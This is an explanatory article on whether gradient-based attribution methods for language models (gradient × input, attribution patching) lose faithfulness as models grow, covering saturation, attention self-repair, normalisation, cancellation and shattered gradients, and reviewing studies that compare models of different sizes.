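# Do gradient explanations fail as language models grow, and can global sensitivity analysis help?

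## What do gradient explanations and global sensitivity analysis measure?

A gradient explanation scores the inputs or internal parts of a neural network. Each score comes from a derivative, which measures how fast the network's output would change if one input moved by a tiny amount from its present value. Researchers use these scores to find out which words in a prompt, or which parts of a language model, helped produce a particular answer. Global sensitivity analysis is a set of statistical methods that modellers use in fields such as climate science and engineering. It also ranks a model's inputs, but it varies all of them over a stated range and divides the resulting variation in the output among them.

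Gradient explanations and global sensitivity analysis can rank the same inputs differently and both be correct, because the first measures a derivative at one point and the second measures each input's share of the output's variation over a range. Much of the disagreement over whether gradient explanations fail in large language models comes from people wanting to measure different quantities.

### The parts of a language model

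A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the network can compute with. The network then outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

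Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a running sum. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds its output to that vector, so at any depth the residual stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

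Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between positions. A head computes a score for each position it can draw on, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the residual stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. Heads, neurons and whole layers are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can score or change one at a time.

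An explanation also needs a single number to explain. Common choices are the logit or log-probability of the predicted token, or the gap in log-probability between a right answer and a wrong one.

### The gradient, and why it is cheap

If f is that number and x₁, x₂ and so on are the inputs, the gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one for each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the gradient to image classifiers. In a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight shows how much that pixel matters. Near any one image, a deep network's score can be approximated by such a sum, with the derivatives as its weights. A saliency map displays the absolute values of these derivatives as an image, marking the pixels that need the smallest change to move the score the most.

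For text, the gradient contains hundreds or thousands of derivatives per token, one for each number in the token's embedding. The researcher also has to reduce these to one score per token, for instance by taking the length of the gradient vector.

Gradients are attractive because they take little compute. Backpropagation stores the network's intermediate values in one forward pass, then computes the derivative for every input and internal activation in one backward pass. It can do this because inputs share parts of the calculation. Suppose that u = 2a + b and f = u², with a = b = 1, so that u = 3 and f = 9. The derivative of f with respect to u is 2u = 6. Multiplying this 6 by 2 gives the derivative for a, which is 12, and multiplying it by 1 gives the derivative for b, which is 6. The program computes the 6 once and uses it for both inputs, and it could use it for a thousand more if they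 also fed into u. Removing tokens one at a time takes a separate run for each token, as Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a university course page on these methods, points out, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 runs.

A derivative measures how quickly the output changes with an input, though, not how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the difference with two investments. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The derivatives are therefore 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more if it goes into the second. But if the investor had put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first would have contributed more to the final capital, $105,000 compared with $10,000.

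Multiplying each derivative by the input's value, or by its distance from some reference value, gives the score called gradient × input:

(xᵢ − reference value) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual method for language models, which multiplies each number in a token's embedding by the matching number in the gradient. The result estimates how much the output would drop if the input went to its reference value. The estimate is exact in a linear model like the investment example. In other models, it extrapolates a straight line from one point, so it can be badly wrong where the output has levelled off and the derivative is near zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists this case, called saturation, among the method's known weaknesses.

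### The same pair of ideas inside the model

To find out which components produced an answer, researchers can likewise either make a change or estimate its effect. For example, the original prompt might be "The capital of France is", and a reference prompt might replace "France" with "Italy". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the reference prompt and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the original prompt, replace that component's activation with the stored one, and measure how much the output changes. If "Paris" becomes much less likely, the component mattered for this answer.

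Every component needs its own run, and there can be a great many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate:

(activation on the reference prompt − activation on the original prompt) × derivative of the output with respect to that activation

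This estimate is gradient × input with an activation in place of the input and the other prompt as the reference. Computing it for every component takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts. Kramár and colleagues suggest ranking components by the estimate, then actually patching only the highest-ranked ones.

| | Make the change and measure | Estimate from the gradient |
|---|---|---|
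| Input tokens | Remove a token: one run per token | Gradient × input: one forward and one backward pass |
| Internal components | Activation patching: one run per component | Attribution patching: two forward passes and one backward pass |

The estimate also applies to the connections between components, of which a large model has billions. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that the gradient describes an infinitesimal change to each connection on its own, so it misses effects that appear only when several connections change together.

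### Faithfulness and its two usual tests

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users spot the model's mistakes, but would have nothing to do with what the model computed. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any approximation of a complicated model will be inaccurate for some inputs.

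The standard tests delete text according to the scores. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that process language, defines both of them in terms of the probability the model gives to its original answer:

comprehensiveness = probability on the full text − probability without the top-scored tokens

sufficiency = probability on the full text − probability with only the top-scored tokens left

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the tokens that mattered should weaken the model's prediction. It should have low sufficiency, because removing the lowest-scored tokens should barely weaken it. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score means that the kept tokens are sufficient. The benchmark repeats both measurements with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averages the results. On movie reviews, plain gradients scored 0.142 for comprehensiveness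 and 0.112 for sufficiency, while a random ordering of the tokens scored 0.058 and 0.330, so the gradients did carry information about that model. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on many randomly masked copies of the text, did better on both measures, scoring 0.187 and 0.093.

Researchers still use both tests on current language models, but they have not agreed on a standard form. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10% to 50% of tokens and measures the model's confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the top one to five tokens in short texts and the top 1% to 5% in long ones, and measures log-probability. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

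Deleting tokens may also leave a prompt unlike anything in the model's training data, and then a fall in probability could reflect the strangeness of the text as much as the loss of evidence. In *ERASER*'s results on articles about clinical trials, the model's confidence rose by 0.138 on average when it saw only the tokens that the gradient ranked highest. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this problem by defining scores as faithful only if they predict the effects of interventions and the model has trained on inputs altered in that way. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that the tests may penalise a method for how much information its deletions destroy, and corrects for the expected loss.

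Both tests make large changes, usually to many tokens at once, whereas a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to one token. A correctly computed gradient can therefore score badly on comprehensiveness. A bad score is evidence against using the gradient to predict the effect of removing tokens, not evidence that the gradient was miscalculated.

### Sharing out the variation

Ancona and colleagues proved a limit on every method that assigns one number to each input. They asked whether the scores of any group of inputs add up to the change in output when the whole group is set to zero. None of the methods they compared, including gradient × input and one-at-a-time removal, can satisfy this condition for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly.

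A two-word prompt shows why. Suppose the output is 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. This is the function f = x₁x₂, which Sarpong and Commey use as a running example. With both words present, gradient × input gives each word a score of 1, and deleting either word lowers the output by 1. But the scores add up to 2, while deleting both words lowers the output by only 1. The words interact, meaning that their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects.

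Global sensitivity analysis measures how much of the variation in the output comes from each input when all the inputs vary. Suppose a separate coin flip decides whether each of the two words stays in the prompt. One third of the output's variance then comes from the first word alone, one third from the second word alone, and one third from the interaction between them. Sobol' indices are shares of this kind. The interaction gets its own share instead of being included in the scores for single words.

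These shares depend on the probability of keeping each word. If that probability is 90%, each word alone accounts for about 47% of the variance and the interaction for only 5%. Shares reported without the input distribution are therefore incomplete.

### Two meanings of "local"

People call gradient explanations local, and they mean two things by it.

One choice is how much to change the input. A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, while deleting a word is a large change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) shows that the best explanation depends on this choice. The paper scores an explanation by how badly it predicts the effect of a chosen kind of change to the input. By this score, the best explanation is the gradient if the change alters one input by an amount that shrinks towards zero, and the measured effect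 of removing the input if the change removes one whole input.

The other meaning of "local" and "global" concerns how many cases an explanation covers. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient methods, calls an explanation local if it concerns a specific decision and global if it concerns how the model makes decisions overall.

The same method can end up on both sides. Ancona and colleagues class gradient × input as global, because it describes the effect of an input relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey class it as local, because it explains a single prediction. Neither is wrong, but a reader who moves between the two papers could easily think so. (To muddy things further, gradient × input is an estimate of a large step that uses only information about an infinitesimal one.)

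The "global" in global sensitivity analysis refers to the range over which the inputs vary, so the analysis does not require many prompts. The coin-flip example used just one, with random masks determining which parts to keep and which to remove. Such an analysis makes large changes to several parts at once, but its result holds only for that prompt. Averaging gradients over 10,000 prompts would give a result about the model's general behaviour, but only about its response to infinitesimal changes. The complaint that gradients are "too local" could therefore refer to the size of the changes or the number of prompts, and using more prompts does not make the changes larger.

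### Three meanings of "scale"

Whether gradient explanations get worse with scale is similarly ambiguous, because a language model can be large in at least three ways.

Parameter count is the number of values set during training, so "70B" in a model's name means 70 billion parameters. Depth is the number of layers between the embeddings and the logits. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Prompt length is the number of tokens in the input, and is a property of the task, not the model.

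Depth, prompt length and parameter count could affect a gradient in different ways. Depth adds nonlinear steps that the derivative must pass through. A longer prompt adds inputs that share the credit, and more places where the same information may occur twice. Parameter count can rise through wider layers alone, without extra depth. The computation required differs too. Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron activations come from roughly 2.6 million neurons, repeated at each of 1,024 positions, so doubling the prompt length doubles the number of activations to score without adding parameters.

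Developers usually make models deeper and wider at the same time. If a gradient method does worse on a 9-billion-parameter model than on a 1-billion-parameter one, we cannot tell from that comparison alone whether depth or width caused the drop. If the prompts were short, we also cannot tell how well the method works on long ones.

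## Why can the gradient be near zero for an input that matters?

An important input may have a gradient near zero because the gradient greatly underestimates how much the output would change if the input were removed. Alternatively, removing the input may barely change the output because something else in the model makes up for the loss. In that case, only changing several things at once would show that the input matters.

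### Saturation

Saturation needs only one input and one rectifier, or ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Take

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, so does f. Beyond x = 1 the quantity inside the ReLU is negative, so f stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is therefore zero, and gradient × input with a reference value of 0 gives 2 × 0 = 0. But moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1, and x accounts for the whole increase. The straight-line estimate can also be too large. At x = 0 the derivative is 1, which predicts that moving x to 2 will raise the output by 2, twice the actual rise.

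In a transformer, the softmax inside each attention head has flat regions of this kind. A head scores each position by combining that position's key vector with a query vector from the current position, and the softmax turns the scores into weights. Kramár and colleagues point out that if only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. The slope at weight s is s(1 − s), which is 0.0099 when a head puts 99% of its weight on one position. Suppose that patching in that position's key from a reference prompt lowers the score by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by about 10 percentage points, to 89%. It actually falls below 0.5%, so the gradient underestimates the change by a factor of about ten.

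Kramár and colleagues looked for such errors in the language model Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and a reference prompt about Beijing. They ranked the model's attention parts by their true patching effects and by the gradient estimates. The gradient estimates ranked many important keys and queries far too low, and patching many of these changed the attention weights a great deal. They then recomputed the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the model, which removed many of the errors. This is good evidence that saturation caused those errors, because the correction changed only the softmax step.

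In earlier work on images, researchers had proposed saturation as one reason why saliency maps fail to highlight important pixels. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that nobody had rigorously verified this or the rival explanations.

The output being explained can also saturate. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If the model gives its answer a probability of 99.9%, this derivative is 0.001. Such a small derivative tends to shrink the scores for the whole prompt, so it affects comparisons between prompts more than the ranking of words within one. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem because the difference is linear in the logits.

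### Attention self-repair

Softmax can also produce a zero gradient when no single weight is close to 0 or 1. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the attention scores for three positions, s₁, s₂ and s₃ the resulting weights, and v₁, v₂ and v₃ the values that the head would copy from each position. (Real values are vectors, but one number per position is enough here.) The head's output is the weighted average

o = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + s₃v₃

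The weights must add up to one, so raising one score takes weight from the other positions:

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sⱼsₖ for every other position k

Multiplying each of these by the matching value and adding up the results gives

∂o/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(vⱼ − o)

The gradient on a score therefore depends on how far that position's value is from the average the head outputs. With weights 0.5, 0.5, 0 and values 1, 1, 0, the output is 1. The gradients on the first two scores are both 0.5 × (1 − 1) = 0.

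If we remove the first score, softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output stays at 1. Removing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. If we remove both, all the weight goes to the third position and the output drops to 0. When one part of a model changes and the rest compensates, this is called self-repair. In *GIM*, Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) call softmax's version attention self-repair. They prove that the gradient on a score is close to zero whenever all the positions with substantial weight contribute about equally to the output.

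Unlike in the saturation example, the gradient correctly estimates the effect of removing one score. If a document gives the date of a battle in two sentences and a head draws equally on both, neither score will appear to matter when patched alone.

The two positions still receive some credit. The derivative of the output with respect to the first value is its weight, 0.5, so gradient × input assigns 0.5 to each of the two values, and together these account for the whole output. The queries and keys lose their credit, as does any earlier component that helped direct the head's attention to those positions. A token's overall score may therefore be too low but not zero.

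Edin and colleagues tested for the effect in real models. Their main example is LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER, a dataset in which the model checks claims against a document. They selected attention patterns in which several positions contributed strongly to the output. For each pattern, they removed the two largest scores separately and added the two effects, then removed both scores together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum, as expected if each position can compensate for the loss of the other. They report similar results for Gemma-2 2B, LLaMA-3.2 3B and Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

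The test by Edin and colleagues shows that softmax hides importance in attention patterns with several strong contributors, which are the ones where self-repair is possible. Because they selected such patterns, the test does not show what share of all attention patterns is affected. I also would not read it as an estimate of how much attention self-repair changes a model's final answers, because they did not run the rest of the model after each removal. They multiplied the new attention weights by gradients from the original run so that later components could not compensate and blur the result.

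Whether zero is the wrong score here depends partly on what credit means. Edin and colleagues use the example of a firing squad: if two soldiers fire at once and either shot would have killed, both are responsible, although neither shot made a difference on its own. They do not give credit to parts of the model that contribute only after something else is removed. Even if Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he survived Sarajevo, cancer was not a cause of his actual death. This way of assigning credit seems right if the aim is to find out what the model used. For someone who wants to know whether deleting one sentence would change the answer, zero is the right score.

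### Normalisation

A typical transformer rescales the residual stream before each layer and again before the logits. It divides the vector by a number proportional to the vector's length, so the result always has about the same size. The usual methods are RMSNorm and LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. If removing one component's output makes the vector shorter, the divisor also falls, so everything that remains is larger after rescaling.

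Suppose two components each add the vector (1.5, 2) to the stream. Their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8). If we remove one component, the stream is (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5, and dividing by the length gives (0.6, 0.8) again, so neither component matters on its own. The gradient along either component's vector is also zero because, as Kramár and colleagues explain, differentiating the step of dividing by the length discards the part of any change that points along the stream and keeps only the part at right angles to it.

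Real components line up with the stream only partly, so normalisation usually hides only part of their effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out how much for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation. If S is the divisor before the change and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

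The direct effect is how much the head's output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later component. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = +0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21, less than half of the direct effect. A 2% rescaling offsets much of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, not just the head's small part.

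Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, chosen as a clear example, on the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The divisor fell on about 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although that head had been pushing the logit up. How a researcher removes a component can affect how important it looks.

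Across several models, normalisation offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as an indication that the mechanism is real, not as a precise estimate. They had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw fractions were often extreme.

### Cancellation

A component can also push the output in opposite directions through its direct effect on the logits and its indirect effects through later layers. Rushing and Nanda describe what they call erasure, in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, whose output depends on the first, subtracts 0.7x. Removing the early component then lowers the logit by only 0.3x. They traced much of this behaviour to small sets of MLP neurons. In Llama-7B, on the tokens where one late head had its largest direct effects, a single neuron offset at least 10% of the head's effect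 in over 40% of cases.

The gradient includes indirect effects, so a low score may simply reflect a small net effect. But when the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can make the estimate much too small. Suppose patching a component would change the output by +10 directly and by −9 indirectly, for a true effect of +1. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

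Kramár and colleagues list cancellation between effects as a separate cause of missed components. To check that it occurs, they divided the size of the direct effect by the size of the total effect for neurons in Pythia-12B. A high ratio means that indirect effects cancelled much of the direct one. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. A correction for cancellation recovered some neurons that had been underrated. Of the three most badly underrated of these, two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects. These three neurons, all from one pair of prompts, show that the problem occurs but are too few to establish how common it is.

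This type of cancellation tends to depend on the exact prompts, and Kramár and colleagues found that correcting for it helped less when they averaged over many pairs. But averaging can also cause cancellation. A component might raise the probability of the right answer on one prompt and lower it on the next, so its average effect is near zero even though it matters on both. Kramár and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging.

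### Shattered gradients

Besides being too small at a given input, the gradient in a deep network may change so quickly between inputs that its value at one is a poor guide to its value at others. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using untrained rectifier networks with random weights. They built small networks that take a single number as input and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2. Neighbouring points had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise.

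They also proved that, in a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between the neuron and the output. With 24 layers, the correlation is about one in 17 million. The gradient is a sum over the paths through the network on which every neuron is active. The proof assumes that each input activates half the neurons in every layer and that a quarter are active for both inputs. So at each layer, half of the neurons active for the first input are also active for the second, and after L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. Because the weights are random, the paths that the inputs do not share add nothing to the correlation.

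The formula applies to typical pairs of inputs, not close neighbours. Two almost identical inputs would activate almost the same neurons, so their gradients would agree much better than 1/2^L suggests. The evidence that the correlation fades between neighbours comes from the experiment with evenly spaced points.

In the proof, the typical size of individual gradients stays the same at every depth, even when they shatter. But a gradient that varies like noise will be close to zero at some inputs by chance, whether or not the input matters. Averaging makes small values more likely, because the mean of 256 unrelated gradients is about one sixteenth as large as a typical one. An average over many prompts could therefore be small even if every gradient in it were large.

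Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, weaken the effect because they provide a path around each layer that is open for every input. In the proof, the route around a layer and the route through it contribute equally to the variance of the gradient. Two inputs share all of the first contribution and half of the second, or three quarters of the total, so the correlation between their gradients after L layers is (3/4)^L. This correlation still falls exponentially with depth, but at 24 layers it is about 0.001, far higher than in the plain network.

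The larger improvement comes from combining skip connections with batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using their mean and spread over a batch of inputs. The correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/√L for a network of L layers, because the sum carried by the skip connections grows with depth and each further layer changes it by a smaller fraction. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of about 0.1, or about 0.7 if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by 0.1. In image classifiers they built with up to 50 layers, the gradients likewise lost their structure in plain networks but kept much of it in networks with skip connections.

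A transformer's residual stream is a chain of skip connections, so the 1/2^L result does not apply to it. The 1/√L result is closer, but it does not transfer directly because transformers normalise the vector at each position rather than across a batch of inputs, and because the proof does not cover attention layers. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect shattering to decrease during training, so it may be weaker in the trained models that researchers explain.

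Erratic gradients are another proposed reason why many saliency maps look speckled. Kim and colleagues questioned whether the speckles carry information. They trained an image classifier on pictures with random noise in one corner and found gradients well away from zero there, although the corner was useless for the task. They concluded that saliency maps can be unfaithful. I am not sure this follows, since a network may respond to pixels that do not help it classify the image, and a faithful map would then highlight them.

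### Which mechanisms should grow with size?

The theory behind these mechanisms says little about size, and most of what it does say concerns depth.

| Mechanism | Width | Depth | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | No prediction | No prediction | No clear prediction |
| Attention self-repair | No prediction | No prediction | Grows if longer prompts repeat the relevant information |
| Normalisation | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |
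| Cancellation | No prediction | More routes that could cancel, but no predicted rate | No prediction |
| Shattered gradients | No effect in the proofs | Grows quickly in plain networks, slowly with skip connections and batch normalisation | Not covered |

For attention self-repair, the prediction about prompt length follows from the softmax calculation, although Edin and colleagues do not make it. If 20 positions hold the same fact and share a head's attention, removing any 19 of them changes nothing. A long prompt that mentions the fact only once does not have this redundancy, so the effect depends on repetition rather than length.

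Saturation could even become milder in long prompts. If one position's score is 10 higher than all the others, it gets over 99% of the weight when there are 100 other positions, but only 69% when there are 10,000, where the curve is no longer flat. However, a model trained on long prompts may learn to produce larger gaps between scores, which would undo this.

The effects along different routes from a component to the output can cancel, and each later layer doubles the number of routes, because a route can pass through the layer or around it. By this count, a component with 10 layers after it has 1,024 routes, and one with 20 has about a million. Kramár and colleagues note that most components' effects hardly depend on most layers, so the number of routes that matter is probably far smaller. Having more routes also doesn't imply that they cancel more exactly.

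Rushing and Nanda give a more speculative reason to worry about depth. If each layer corrects part of the error remaining in the prediction, later layers will partly compensate for any component a researcher removes, and a deeper model has more layers that can do so. They also mention, as evidence against this idea, that later layers do not seem to compensate for some basic heads, such as those that continue a repeated pattern.

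The effect of normalisation depends on how closely a component's output aligns with the rest of the residual stream. Random vectors are closer to perpendicular in wider models, which would weaken the effect. But trained components often favour the same answer, and there is no theory of how their alignment changes as models grow.

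## Do gradient explanations get worse as models grow?

Six studies make it possible to compare gradient explanations across language models of different sizes. One reports a decline, and the other five show no consistent trend. Scores often differ more between tasks, model families and ways of measuring faithfulness than between sizes. So there is not yet good evidence for or against a general decline. Most of the models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and size was never the only difference between them.

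### The study that reports a decline

Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, gave models prompts with several worked examples followed by a question. In one task, the examples turn "aa" into "aaaa" and "hh" into "hhhh", which fits both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. One further example turns "vvv" into "vvvvv", which fits only adding two. The model then has to complete "i", which becomes "iii" under the first rule and "ii" under the second. Only the "vvv" example shows which rule applies, so a good explanation should give it a high score.

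Four more tasks have the same structure, with rules about features such as the position of a letter or the tense of a verb. The sixth only requires the model to look up a value given earlier in the prompt. Each task had 360 questions. In the main experiment, with ten examples per prompt, Ye and colleagues added up the token scores within each example and checked whether the decisive example ranked in the top two. A random ranking would place it there 20% of the time.

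They tested Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Mistral-7B. With one exception, they first trained the models on each task, and they left out questions that a model got wrong. Their gradient methods were the summed absolute gradient, gradient × input, and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual input. These methods tended to do worse in larger models. Asking the model to name the most helpful example worked better in larger models, most clearly on the look-up task and one of the letter tasks.

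Ye and colleagues describe the decline as a tendency and do not quantify it in their text. Every method did poorly on the three tasks about verbs, tense and adjectives. Those tasks could hardly have shown a decline, because a method that already does badly in a small model has little room to get worse.

A bigger worry is that the decisive example may not have determined the model's answer. When Ye and colleagues removed it, Gemma-2-2B defaulted to one rule. In one task, the answer was either the letter in a certain position or the odd one out, and the model nearly always chose by position. It was right 98% of the time when that was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time when it was not. So the model would have answered about half the questions correctly without the decisive example.

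Removing examples one at a time therefore put the decisive example in the top two only 58% of the time on this task, compared with 93% on the adding-or-doubling task, where the model's preference was weaker. If a score is meant to predict the effect of removal, a low score for the "decisive" example is often correct. Larger models might have stronger default rules, and the measured accuracy of gradient methods would then fall with size even if the gradients were just as faithful. Ye and colleagues report this removal check only for Gemma-2-2B, so we do not know whether the larger models had stronger default rules.

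### Errors in attribution patching

Researchers can avoid this problem inside the model by measuring each component's true effect. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) patched components one at a time and compared the results with the gradient estimates. They averaged the estimation errors for the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of the true effects. An error of 20% means that these estimates were off by a fifth of that range on average.

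They used three tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the reference prompt swaps the names. In factual recall, it completes a fact. In the greater-than task, it has to continue with a number larger than one earlier in the prompt. These are the errors before any correction:

| Model | Parameters | Indirect object | Factual recall | Greater-than |
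|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 18.1% | – | 44.1% |
| Pythia | 410 million | 22.3% | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 14.8% | 41.6% | – |
| Gemma-2 | 2 billion | 16.5% | 51.7% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 19.8% | 53.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 9 billion | – | 60.8% | – |

On the indirect-object task, Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its error is less than two percentage points higher. On the greater-than task, the two smallest models have the largest errors.

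The factual recall results are less reassuring. Pythia, the smallest model, has the largest error, so there is no steady trend across all five models. Among the other four, however, the error rises with each increase in model size. It rises from 51.7% to 60.8% between the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma-2, the only two models from the same family. I would give this comparison more weight than those between families, but it covers only one pair of models on one task, with 55 prompts for each model.

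### Scores for words in the prompt

Edin and colleagues computed gradient × input for seven models on six datasets, including yes/no questions, fact checking and sentiment classification. They replaced tokens with a space, in order of their scores, and measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The table gives the averages over the six datasets. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

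| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The results differ across the three model families. On BoolQ, the dataset of yes/no questions, comprehensiveness fell from 0.09 to 0.00 between the two Gemma models but rose from 0.27 to 0.57 between the two Qwen models. Qwen's comprehensiveness improved on all six datasets, while its sufficiency improved on two and got worse on three.

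Llama comes closest to showing a decline on both tests. Sufficiency got worse on all six datasets from 3 to 8 billion parameters, and comprehensiveness got worse on five. But comprehensiveness had improved on five of the six from 1 to 3 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter model comes from an earlier release than the other two.

For Gemma, comprehensiveness fell on four datasets, while sufficiency improved on all six. This could happen if the larger model is less sensitive to missing words. Removing the top-scored tokens would then do less damage, which lowers comprehensiveness, and so would removing the lowest-scored ones, which improves sufficiency. The results for other methods offer some support for this. On BoolQ, comprehensiveness fell from 0.51 to 0.20 for integrated gradients and from 0.59 to 0.43 for GIM, the corrected gradient method that Edin and colleagues propose. When every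 method's score drops, the drop is weak evidence that any one of them got worse.

Two other groups chose models of several sizes to see how size affects faithfulness. Both used softened versions of the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. They treat each token's score as a probability and randomly blank out parts of its embedding accordingly, instead of deleting the top-ranked tokens. Both groups report the logarithm of the ratio between each result and the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random.

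In *ReAGent*, Zhao and Shan (2024) tested six older models on three text-generation tasks. For OPT models with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the soft comprehensiveness of gradient × input was 0.24, −0.12 and 0.19. For GPT models with 354 million, 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, it was 1.94, 2.64 and 1.86. The score doesn't rise or fall steadily with size in either family. At every size, the two families' scores differ by at least 1.6, about twice the largest difference within either family.

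Soft sufficiency does not show a decline either. The scores were −0.15, −0.37 and −0.13 for OPT, and −0.08, −0.18 and 0.37 for GPT. Gradient × input therefore did worse than random in five of the six models, including the smallest ones.

Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Noiser*, added the two soft measures together. Their tasks were completing a fact, predicting the second word of a related pair such as Japan and Tokyo after a distracting sentence, and continuing a biography. Gradient × input scored as follows in the smaller and larger model of each family:

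| Models | Facts | Word pairs | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.21 to 0.46 | 3.90 to 1.54 | 3.43 to 1.39 |
| Gemma-2, 2B to 9B | 0.52 to 1.03 | – | 1.58 to 2.60 |
| Llama, 1B to 8B | 0.71 to 0.59 | 1.73 to 2.08 | 1.84 to 1.37 |

Four of these scores rise and four fall. (The word-pair results for Gemma are identical at both sizes for eight of the ten methods tested. This is probably a copying error, so the table leaves them out.)

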